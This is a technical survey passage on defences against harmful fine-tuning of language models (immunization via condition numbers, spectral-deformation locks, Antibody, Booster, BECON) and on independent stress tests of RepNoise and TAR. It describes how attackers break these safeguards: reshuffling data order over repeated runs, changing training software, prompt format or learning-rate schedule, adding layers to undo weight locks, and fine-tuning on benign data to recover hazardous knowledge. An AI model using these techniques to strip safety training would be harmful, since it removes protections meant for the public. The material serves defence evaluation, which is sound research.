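The gradient is $(x, 100y)$. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.99 and sets $y$ to zero. A model that starts at $x = 10$, $y = 0$ therefore needs 69 steps to cover half the distance to the minimum. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but above 0.02 any error in $y$ grows at every step. A large condition number slows training in this way, because the steep direction limits the learning rate and the gentle direction needs a higher one.

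If the starting point is instead $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the loss is still 50 and the condition number is the same, but a single step reaches the minimum. A large condition number slows an attacker only if the harmful task requires movement in the low-curvature directions.

### Raising the condition number of one task

Zheng and colleagues built their method on a standard result for gradient descent. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, then with a suitable learning rate

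$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

where $w^*$ is the minimum. With $\kappa = 100$, the right-hand side shrinks by only 1% per step. But this is an upper limit on the remaining distance, and the second starting point shows that the true distance can be far smaller.

They studied an attacker who keeps the released network fixed and trains only a new linear layer on the features it produces, a technique known as linear probing. For a linear network $\theta$ and a squared-error loss, the Hessian of the harmful task is

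$$H_{\text{harm}} = \theta^\top K_{\text{harm}}\, \theta, \qquad K_{\text{harm}} = X_{\text{harm}}^\top X_{\text{harm}}$$

where $X_{\text{harm}}$ holds the harmful inputs. They define a model as immunized if its features make the harmful task's condition number much larger than the raw inputs do, leave the ordinary task's condition number no larger, and preserve performance on the ordinary task.

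Suppose the inputs have two features. The harmful data vary equally in both, with variance 1, while the ordinary data have variance 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. If the network multiplies the first feature by 10, the harmful task's condition number rises from 1 to 100 and the ordinary task's falls from 100 to 1. If the two datasets varied in the same way, any change to the network would affect both tasks equally. Zheng and colleagues show that immunization depends on how the main directions of variation in the two datasets line up. This could be a problem for language models, since harmful and harmless requests share much of their vocabulary and grammar.

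Their training loss adds two penalties to the ordinary one. The penalty that worsens the harmful task's conditioning is

$$R_{\text{ill}}(H) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\|H\|_F^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

Here the non-zero singular values of $H$ are the curvatures, $k$ is how many there are, $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The denominator is half the gap between the average squared curvature and the smallest one, so the penalty falls as the curvatures become less equal. A second penalty evens out the curvature of the ordinary task. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty alone moves the condition number in the intended direction. They acknowledge that this guarantee may not hold in real training, which combines both penalties with the ordinary loss.

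The "harmful" tasks in the experiments were harmless stand-ins, such as predicting house prices or recognising car models. The table shows the factor by which immunization multiplied each condition number.

| Network and stand-in task | Harmful task | Ordinary task | Accuracy on ordinary task, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | |
| Linear, handwritten digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | |
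| ResNet18, car models | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2, 62.4 |
| ResNet18, country of a photo | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT, car models | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT, country of a photo | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8, 83.2 |

The last four rows are for deep image classifiers, which the theory doesn't cover. Conditioning still changed in the intended direction in all of them, though ResNet18 lost up to six points of accuracy on ImageNet, its original task. In the car experiments, linear probes also learned more slowly on the immunized networks than on those from rival methods.

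The method hasn't carried over to language models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to Llama2-7B and fine-tuned the model on customer data that was 20% harmful. Harmful scores were 38.6 on SST2, 38.0 on news classification and 27.8 on GSM8K, slightly worse than SFT's 36.3, 34.6 and 23.9. A rival team made this adaptation, so a better one may exist. But the original method only conditions the training of a final layer, whereas LoRA changes weights throughout the model.

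### Locking all training, and the limits of doing so

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposed a lock that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. The paper compared the lock to digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films and music, and considered whether laws against breaking such protections could support it.

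The lock changes the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the rest of the network. Raising that singular value therefore increases the curvature, unless the other factors are close to zero. A compensating layer cancels the change to the matrix, so the model's answers stay the same.

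Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, 2 and 3. Changing them to 2,000 and 0.003 still gives 6. But raising the second weight by 0.001 now raises the output by 2 instead of 0.002, so training needs a much smaller learning rate to stay stable. If the weights are rescaled far enough, any stable learning rate is so small that the progress is lost to rounding.

On Llama-3.1-8B, after five layers were stretched by a factor of 10,000, every attempt to relearn hazardous biology broke down at all five learning rates tested. Ordinary benchmark scores changed by about a point at most, even with much larger factors. Harmful fine-tuning required a factor of a million before every run failed. Smaller factors can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, with a factor of 1,000, runs reached a high harmful score or broke down after an average of 33 steps instead of 293, and their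 final harmful score still averaged 0.67. Rosati and colleagues explain that the stretch also enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training until the steps become unstable.

The lock fails the trainability condition by design, so it is no use to a fine-tuning service. For released weights, *Limits* also proves that it can't provide lasting security. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with $n$ layers. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce $M$ to

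$$M^{1/k}$$

at the cost of at most $(k-1)n$ extra linear layers. If the defender sets $M$ to a million, an attacker willing to train a model about three times as large can bring it down to 100. If the defender squares $M$ to a trillion, the attacker needs a model about six times as large for the same result. In a test on a small language model, undoing factors between 100,000 and 10 million took a model roughly 4 to 10 times as large.

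A companion theorem extends the result to every method that raises curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, have bounded first and second derivatives. Under these conditions, unlimited curvature can come only from the weight matrices, which the attacker can change. Applying the theorem to common modern architectures requires further technical assumptions.

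Rosati and colleagues conclude more broadly that no method that works only by slowing training can guarantee security. Their argument for this is weaker than their theorems. Rosati and colleagues rule out trapping the attacker in a poor minimum because earlier work suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, but CLAMP seems to attempt this. They also doubt that flattening the loss will help, because a flatter surface allows a larger learning rate. They still think defences that slow training could prevent accidental misuse or deter attackers with little skill or computing power.

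### Antibody: a flat start and a filtered training run

A fine-tuning service can set the learning rate itself, so customers can't use larger steps to make up for a flat loss surface. Nguyen and colleagues designed Antibody for this setting. According to their conference slides, the alignment stage is meant to increase the number of steps needed to make the model harmful, and the fine-tuning stage is meant to let the model learn from benign examples but not from harmful ones.

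The alignment part penalizes sharpness, the largest drop in harmful loss $h$ available within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(w) = h(w) - \min_{\|v - w\| \le \rho} h(v)$$

In practice, Antibody estimates the minimum with one normalized harmful step, which gives Booster's penalty. Booster multiplies it by a constant, while Antibody recalculates the multiplier at every training step:

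$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{a_t - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}^\top \nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}$$

$a_t$ sets the minimum progress towards flatness. If the ordinary alignment gradient already makes that much progress, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise, Antibody adds just enough of the sharpness gradient to reach the minimum.

During the customer's fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example a score that compares the probability of the customer's answer $y_i$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$:

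$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is that example's share of the training step, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. Suppose a batch has three benign examples with $r_i/\tau = 2$ and one harmful example with $r_i/\tau = -2$. Antibody gives each benign example about 33% of the step and the harmful one about 0.6%, whereas ordinary training would give each example 25%.

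This works only while the model still prefers to refuse harmful prompts. Antibody therefore adds a term to the alignment stage that simulates one harmful step and trains the model to keep giving stock refusals afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of adding each part in turn, using Llama2-7B and GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.2:

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
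|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Add flatness at alignment | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| Add reweighting during fine-tuning | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| Add refusal term at alignment | 1.24 | 15.07 |

Flatness accounts for nearly half of the total reduction and all of the gain in accuracy. The rest of the reduction comes from reweighting and the term that supports it. On the same test, Booster alone scored 9.06, so Antibody's changing multiplier did no better than Booster's constant one. In a later comparison by largely the same team, Antibody's whole alignment stage scored 10.87. Antibody's advantage over Booster therefore seems to come from its fine-tuning stage, and anyone who downloaded the weights could train without that stage.

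For a hosted service, the combination works very well on narrow tasks. The harmful score was 1.48 on SST2 and 1.24 on news sorting, and on GSM8K it stayed below 1.3 as the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.25. The defense was again much weaker when the model was fine-tuned on general instructions. On AlpacaEval, Antibody had a harmful score of 24.18, compared with 11.44 for Lisa, and its accuracy was about three points below SFT's.

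*Gradient Immunity* (2026) shrinks harmful gradients more directly, by adding layers to the model. A gate in one layer sets the gradient to zero for inputs it classifies as protected, and an adapter corrects the distortion this layer would otherwise cause in the model's answers. The provider sets the gate's threshold using a reference set of harmful data, so protection probably depends on how closely an attacker's examples resemble that set.

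### BECON: why conditioning needs a plateau

BECON, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combines a large condition number with the kind of plateau that Booster aims for. Let $G_t$ be the gap between the harmful loss after $t$ steps and its lowest possible value. For $\kappa > 2$ and learning rates $\eta$ from $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ up to $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, the theory gives

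$$G_{t+1} \ge \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t+1)} G_0 - \Big(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\Big)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t-i)}\|\nabla h(w_i)\|^2$$

The published formula starts the sum at $i = 1$, but the proof also requires the first gradient. The first term stays large when the condition number $\kappa$ is large. The second term subtracts an amount that grows with the gradients along the training path. To guarantee a large remaining gap, a defender therefore needs a large $\kappa$ and small gradients.

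Both starting points in the two-weight example have $G_0 = 50$ and $\kappa = 100$. At $x = 10$, $y = 0$ the squared gradient is 100, so the formula guarantees a gap of at least 47.5 after one step, and the true gap is 49.0. At $x = 0$, $y = 1$ the squared gradient is 10,000. The formula then gives about −50, which guarantees nothing, and the true gap is zero.

The example also suggests an answer to the objection that flat surfaces allow larger steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, an attacker could set the learning rate to 1 and reach the minimum in one step from any starting point. A curvature of 100 in $y$ keeps the usable learning rate below 0.02, so the attacker can't take larger steps to make up for the slow progress on the plateau.

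The proof assumes that the harmful loss curves upward in every direction and that the attacker uses gradient descent with the full dataset at each step. Neither assumption holds in the experiments, which fine-tune language models in small batches with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The formula also involves gradients along the whole attack, whereas BECON flattens the loss only near the released weights. The theory therefore gives a reason to combine the two goals, but not a guarantee for a language model.

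### Four terms and a cheap estimate of curvature

BECON minimises

$$L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cn-min}} - \lambda_3 L_{\text{cn-max}}$$

with $\lambda_1 = 5$ and $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0.1$. The first term is the usual loss on safe answers. The plateau term is Booster's penalty, except that BECON gives more weight to examples whose loss changes most.

The last two terms estimate the smallest and largest curvatures without computing the Hessian. BECON splits each batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and computes the average gradient $g_k$ of each:

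$$L_{\text{cn-min}} = \min_k \|g_k\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{cn-max}} = \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

Gradients can be used to estimate curvature because the Gauss-Newton approximation estimates the Hessian from products of gradients. Suppose the four gradients have squared lengths of 1, 4, 9 and 25. With these batch sizes, the largest curvature in the estimate is at least 25 and the smallest non-zero one is at most 1, so the estimated condition number is at least 25. Training reduces the smallest squared length and increases the largest.

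This is a rough estimate because four gradients can describe at most four directions, while LoRA trains millions of weights. The approximation also requires answers sampled from the model, but BECON uses the real harmful answers to save time. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the sampled version, and harmful scores changed by at most 1.7 points. They measured the curvature directly for one small part of a 600-million-weight model, and the condition number of that part did rise during training.

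The terms partly conflict because the plateau term shrinks the harmful gradient of the whole batch, while the last term rewards a large gradient in one group. Their balance presumably matters, and Nguyen and colleagues used the same set of values for all the hosted-service tests.

### Results for a hosted service

The main tests used 1,000 customer examples with a harmful ratio of 0.2 and averaged three runs. The alignment, attack and test data didn't overlap.

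| Model | Task | Harmful score, SFT (%) | Harmful score, Booster (%) | Harmful score, conditioning only (%) | Harmful score, BECON (%) | Accuracy, Booster (%) | Accuracy, BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | SST2 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama2-7B | News | 34.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| Llama2-7B | GSM8K | 23.9 | 9.1 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
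| Gemma2-9B | SST2 | 40.8 | 28.5 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | News | 39.9 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | GSM8K | 32.1 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | SST2 | 33.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | News | 31.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 14.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 68.6 | 67.9 |

In a comparison that also included Vaccine and Lisa, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine settings. Its lead over Booster was large on Gemma2-9B but could be chance on Qwen2-7B, where the scores differed by less than a point. When the attack used harmful examples from another source, at a harmful ratio of 0.1, BECON's harmful scores on the three tasks were between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for SFT.

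The comparison leaves out the full version of Antibody, which scored better on the same Llama2-7B tests (1.5, 1.2 and 1.2). BECON is the stronger method if the provider can act only at the alignment stage. A provider that also controls the fine-tuning has good reason to reweight the customer's examples.

The main ablation, on Llama2-7B and GSM8K, supports the theory well. The harmful score was 23.94 with SFT, 20.13 with conditioning alone, 10.40 with the plateau alone and 3.72 with both. But conditioning alone helped less here than in any of the other eight settings. It did as well as the full method on Llama2-7B with the news task, and better on the newer Qwen3-4B with GSM8K (3.05 compared with 4.77). It also beat Booster, which has nearly the same plateau term, in five of the nine settings. A plateau therefore isn't always necessary, at least with this estimate of curvature.

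It is less clear that the conditioning terms work by changing the condition number. One of them shrinks the smallest group gradient, which may create a plateau for some examples. The adapted version of Zheng and colleagues' method also targets the condition number but gave no protection. An experiment that raised the condition number while keeping the harmful gradients fixed would help separate the effect of the condition number from that of a plateau.

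Before any attack, the BECON model gave unsafe answers to 0.67% of test prompts, compared with 0.81% for the SFT model, so its plateau isn't near a harmful minimum.

### What BECON costs the customer

BECON had mixed effects on the general abilities of Llama2-7B. Accuracy fell from 45.7% without immunization to 45.1% with it on MMLU, from 76.3% to 71.7% on the easy version of ARC, a science test, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It rose from 38.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

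Trainability was better. After fine-tuning on clean data, the BECON model was within half a point of the non-immunized model on SST2 and more than four points ahead on news classification. On GSM8K it reached 16.0%, compared with 18.2% for the non-immunized model. But a model with plain supervised alignment reached only 12.2% after the same fine-tuning, so a provider already using that alignment would improve its customers' GSM8K results by switching to BECON. Switching would slow the alignment stage. BECON took 5.7 hours on Llama2-7B, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise in the same comparison, though its peak memory of 60 GB was lower than theirs.

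## How the methods fare under stronger attacks and in other researchers' tests

Most of the results above come from people who designed the defence being tested or a rival to it. They chose the attack, the settings for the competing methods and the scoring, so even an honest test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the designers' own attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes, and both defences often failed (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025).

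### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues chose these two defences because their designers had clearly stated which attackers they were meant to stop and when they would fail. They tested the designers' released models, which rules out mistakes in rebuilding the defences, and attacked them only by fine-tuning, as the designers had. They tested only the version of TAR that restricts hazardous biology, because TAR's benefit for refusals was small even in the original paper.

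| Defence | What changed | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Order of the attacker's examples, five runs | Harmful score of 0.10 to 0.13 at the two higher learning rates | Worst run about as harmful as the undefended model |
| RepNoise | Training software | As above | About as harmful as the undefended model, and more consistently |
| TAR | Order of the attacker's examples, five runs | WMDP accuracy near 25% in two attacks and about 45% in a third | Highest accuracy above 60% in all three |
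| TAR, first release | Prompt format and method of reading answers, with no fine-tuning | 24% | Above 45% |

Without TAR, the same Llama model scored about 71% on the biology questions, so an attacker who kept the best of five runs recovered most of the knowledge.

The original RepNoise attack used its examples in a fixed order and always picked the model's most likely next word, so repeating it gave the same result. The TAR tests had also reused data orders by mistake. When Qi and colleagues restored the shuffling, the published scores still fell within the range of the new ones, so the original results were real but happened to be favourable.

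An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of breaking the defence, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or 87%. Running five of the larger attacks on RepNoise would take a little over two hours.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same instability in 2026. In one of their harmful-only attacks, RepNoise had a harmful score of 9.63 (lower is safer) and their own method, BECON, had 34.33. With two more random seeds, RepNoise scored 46.21 and 42.20, while BECON stayed at about 33. Averaged over the three seeds, RepNoise was no safer than BECON.

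The original code for attacking RepNoise computed the loss on the harmful answers, the prompts, and the blank padding that makes examples equally long. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program and computed the loss only on the answers, the attack worked more reliably. They also changed the method for choosing the model's output words during testing, so the training software may not account for the whole difference.

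They also examined why TAR resists some attacks. In those runs, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could learn. A different learning-rate schedule prevented this without noticeably more computation, and the attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on the attacker's training being unstable at the start.

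Averaging results across attacks had hidden some of this weakness. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks, but 20 of them were the same attack on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence.

Another problem was that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and carry out the attack. Qi and colleagues built non-overlapping sets, with up to 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test, and found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one. The overlap may not have been decisive, because they had already broken RepNoise on the overlapping data using their training software.

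### What the defended models could still do

Researchers usually score WMDP by checking which answer letter the model considers most probable. TAR's first release scored 24% this way, about the same as guessing. Adding a start-of-text marker raised the score to 39.8%. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, the model answered in sentences, and human readers and GPT-4o both judged more than 45% of the answers correct. Nobody had fine-tuned the model between these tests, so it had kept much of the knowledge. Letter scores depend on format even without a defence, since the chat format lowered the undefended model's score from 71.1% to 56.5%.

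Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second version, because biology texts had slipped into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. It scored between 24% and 28% in every format, but it had become much worse at harmless biology. Asked what microbiology is, it produced fragments of computer code and of several languages. It did badly on other subjects too:

| Measure | Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | TAR, second release (%) |
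|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Unsafe answers, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 18.8 |

Each figure is the better score from two prompt formats. With the worse format, the TAR model solved none of the programming problems. The loss on MMLU, the measure in TAR's main results, is modest because the model is scored only on which answer letter it gives the highest probability. The other ability tests in the table require written answers, and the model often produced nonsense. The last two rows show that restricting one kind of knowledge also weakened the model's refusals of other harmful requests.

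Qi and colleagues propose testing any claim that a defence has erased knowledge by training the model on data without that knowledge and seeing whether the knowledge comes back. Both defences failed this test. RepNoise models largely resumed answering harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples, whether these taught the model to be obedient or were ordinary instructions. Earlier research had selected the ordinary instructions for their effect on safety, so a typical customer's file would probably do less damage. A filter for harmful content would still be unlikely to reject the selected instructions.

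The TAR model recovered most of its accuracy on hazardous biology after training only on harmless text about subjects TAR was not meant to affect, although this took nearly three times as much computing as the comparable attack with hazardous text. Its scores on chemical security and cybersecurity also recovered in some runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a rise of only two points after training on economics texts, so the amount of recovery evidently depends on which harmless data is used.

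### How the designers replied

Huang and colleagues responded in their paper on Booster, a defence that Qi and colleagues had not tested. They describe the failures of RepNoise and TAR as "corner attack cases" and accept that these might expose a weakness in alignment-stage defences generally. They still favour more research on the approach, even though a defender who acts so early can't predict later attacks.

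A customer who submits the same file twice may get a new data order by chance, so this change can easily occur in ordinary use. Some of the other changes are closer to corner cases, at least for a conventional fine-tuning service, where the provider mainly needs to test the defence with the software and settings it actually uses.

Rosati and colleagues write that stronger attacks with a thorough search for settings can still defeat RepNoise, and that people shouldn't yet consider it a comprehensive defence. They also think defenders are unlikely to have harmful examples that closely resemble an attacker's. They think more defence data and a better search for settings might help, but RepNoise needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every prompt, which makes data expensive to collect.

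Qi and colleagues say that RepNoise and TAR may make some attacks harder, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful even if a determined attacker could get around it. They object to claims that go beyond the attacks tested. They compare a well-stated claim to a burglary rating for a safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### One defence in several papers

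The table below shows comparisons by other teams. The scores from Rosati and colleagues are average probabilities of harm or toxicity, from 0 to 1, and the TAR figures are accuracy on WMDP. The rest are percentages of unsafe answers, and the undefended model in those comparisons is one trained with plain supervised alignment (SFT).

| Defence | Tested by | Model | Data and attack | Without defence | With defence |
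|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Rosati and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 1,000 harmful questions, lowest learning rate | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Vaccine | Rosati and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10,000 harmful questions, lowest learning rate | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Vaccine | Rosati and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 351 toxic texts, highest learning rate | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Vaccine | Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | SST2, average over harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2 | 33.58 | 28.20 |
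| Vaccine | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama2-7B | SST2, harmful ratio 0.2 | 36.29 | 44.16 |
| Vaccine | Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | SST2, harmful ratio 0.2 | 40.77 | 51.65 |
| Vaccine | Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | SST2, harmful ratio 0.2 | 33.86 | 29.80 |
| RepNoise | Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | SST2, average over harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2 | 33.58 | 31.02 |
| RepNoise | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | SST2, harmful ratio 0.1 | 25.50 | 33.90 |
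| Booster | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama2-7B | SST2, harmful ratio 0.2 | 36.29 | 14.31 |
| Booster | Yi and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | 500 harmful examples and nothing else | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| TAR | Qi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hazardous biology texts, best of five runs | About 71% | Above 60% |

Booster performs best. A rival team found that it still worked well on mostly harmless data but did not help against the large harmful-only dataset. In the Booster experiments, RepNoise was barely better than plain alignment, and on Qwen2-7B it was worse. Vaccine's results are inconsistent: it did no better than the undefended model in most of the harmful-only tests, and it made two of the three models in the 2026 SST2 comparison more harmful.

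It would be a mistake to rank the methods by these raw scores. Four papers tested Vaccine on what sounds like the same experiment, with Llama2-7B fine-tuned on SST2 data that was 20% harmful:

| Experiments | Harmful score, SFT (%) | Harmful score, Vaccine (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, for Vaccine | 60.0 | 56.6 | −3.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, for T-Vaccine | 71.89 | 45.71 | −26.2 |
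| Huang and colleagues, for Booster | 61.7 | 55.2 | −6.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, for BECON | 36.29 | 44.16 | +7.9 |

The SFT scores alone differ by nearly 36 points, more than any effect of Vaccine. Comparing each defence with the baseline in the same paper is fairer than comparing raw scores, but here even the direction of Vaccine's effect changes between papers. Results also differed on GSM8K. Averaged over several harmful ratios, Vaccine roughly halved the harmful score in the Booster experiments, from 27.6 to 14.5, but hardly changed it in the BECON experiments, from 16.5 to 15.7.

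Some of this variation comes from the data. The Vaccine experiments used 2,000 alignment examples, and the later ones used about 5,000. Only Nguyen and colleagues kept the alignment, attack and test sets fully separate.

The choice of starting model can also put a defence at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues tested RepNoise on a model without earlier safety training, which probably made RepNoise less effective.

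Scoring methods also differ. Rosati and colleagues report the average probability of harm that a classifier assigns to answers, while other studies report the percentage of answers classified as unsafe. If every answer had a probability of 0.4, the average would be 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.5 the percentage of unsafe answers would be zero. The classifier in the Booster and BECON experiments agreed with human judgements 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the answers, so its errors could hide small differences between defences.

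Tuning may matter just as much. Huang and colleagues tried five strengths for Vaccine before choosing one, but they report only one setting for RepNoise and no search. This could seriously handicap RepNoise, because doubling its learning rate in the original experiments was enough to make the defence fail. When a defence scores poorly in a paper that proposes a competing method, the settings may be the cause.

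### Several defences under one protocol

Testing every defence with the same data, model and classifier removes many of these differences. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a harmful-only attack on Llama2-7B. After five epochs, the mildest version, the harmful score was 1.00 for BECON, 1.43 for Booster, 1.57 for Vaccine, 13.02 for RepNoise and 42.63 for TAR. After 100 epochs, all five scored between 51.93 and 59.37. Six defences converged in the same way under Zloczower and colleagues' strongest attack on a Llama model.

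Vaccine's low score after the mild attack is surprising because it did worse than SFT on SST2 in the same paper. A harmful-only dataset isn't necessarily a harder test than a mixed one. Vaccine scored 30.04 after 20 epochs of harmful-only training, compared with 44.16 in the SST2 experiment, which had the same learning rate but used film reviews for four-fifths of the data. The harmful-only results use one seed, so the order of the closest methods could easily change.

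Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench toolkit makes such comparisons easier. It provides new implementations of seven alignment-stage defences, including Booster, T-Vaccine, SDD and TAR, so researchers can attack them all with the same code. To check the T-Vaccine implementation, they repeated one of the original tests on Llama-2-7B with a harmful ratio of 0.1 and got a harmful score of 7%, about half the figure in the original paper. The defence still worked in their test, but even a faithful repetition can evidently change a score by a factor of about two.

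Researchers who share a protocol still have to decide which measure to trust. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the attack removed most of the Vaccine model's refusals, but the count of harm-related words, a misleading measure, didn't change.

### More harmful data, a larger share, or unfamiliar data

An attacker can strengthen a dataset by adding harmful examples, by removing harmless ones so that the harmful share rises, or by using a kind of harmful data that the defender didn't prepare for. On the available evidence, adding examples is the most reliable method, especially when it also lengthens the training. In the Booster experiments, larger datasets with the same harmful ratio weakened Booster's protection and made models trained with RepNoise and Vaccine almost as harmful as those trained with SFT.

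The share of harmful examples in the dataset matters much less than it seems to. The usual test raises that share while keeping the dataset the same size, which also raises the number of harmful examples. The two effects can be separated in Huang and colleagues' results, because some of their SST2 datasets had the same number of harmful examples but different numbers of harmless ones.

| Harmful examples | Size of dataset | Harmful ratio | SFT (%) | RepNoise (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) |
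|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.10 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.10 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |

In every pair, the dataset with the lower harmful ratio produced the more harmful model, whichever defence the model had. All 12 matching comparisons on GSM8K had the same result. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because the runs share the same few aligned models, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

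The likely reason is again the number of training steps, which is higher for the larger dataset over the same 20 passes. The optimizer, AdamW, keeps its steps at roughly the same size even when the harmful part of each batch is smaller, so more steps can move the weights further. A customer can't make a fixed number of harmful examples safe by adding harmless ones, at least if the number of passes stays the same.

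Attacks that use unfamiliar data can succeed with far fewer examples, but the effect depends heavily on the defence. With its published seed, RepNoise withstood 10,000 familiar harmful examples but failed after repeated training on 100 questions from HEx-PHI. BECON's harmful score hardly changed on GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.1. It was 2.48 with harmful examples from another source and 2.20 with familiar ones. This was not a severe test, because the unfamiliar examples were the weaker attack on the SFT model, which scored 11.30 with them and 15.59 with the familiar ones.

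Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from their defence data. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, researchers have tested Vaccine, Booster and related methods mainly on familiar harmful data and haven't systematically examined attacks that use other kinds.

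## What happens when the training settings change

Most successful results so far come from a narrow range of training settings. Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine and Booster by fine-tuning with LoRA, the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Nguyen and colleagues used the same settings for BECON, with 20 epochs in batches of 16. A provider can enforce such settings on its own machines, but the results are weak evidence of how the defenses perform in jobs that need a higher learning rate or more epochs.

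### How far a training run can travel

Booster and BECON flatten the harmful loss only within about 0.1 of the released weights, the length of the step they simulate. Whether the protection survives a whole job depends on how far the job moves the weights. With AdamW, each step usually changes a weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$, so after $T$ steps the weight has moved by at most about

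$$\eta \times T$$

and it gets that far only if every step points the same way.

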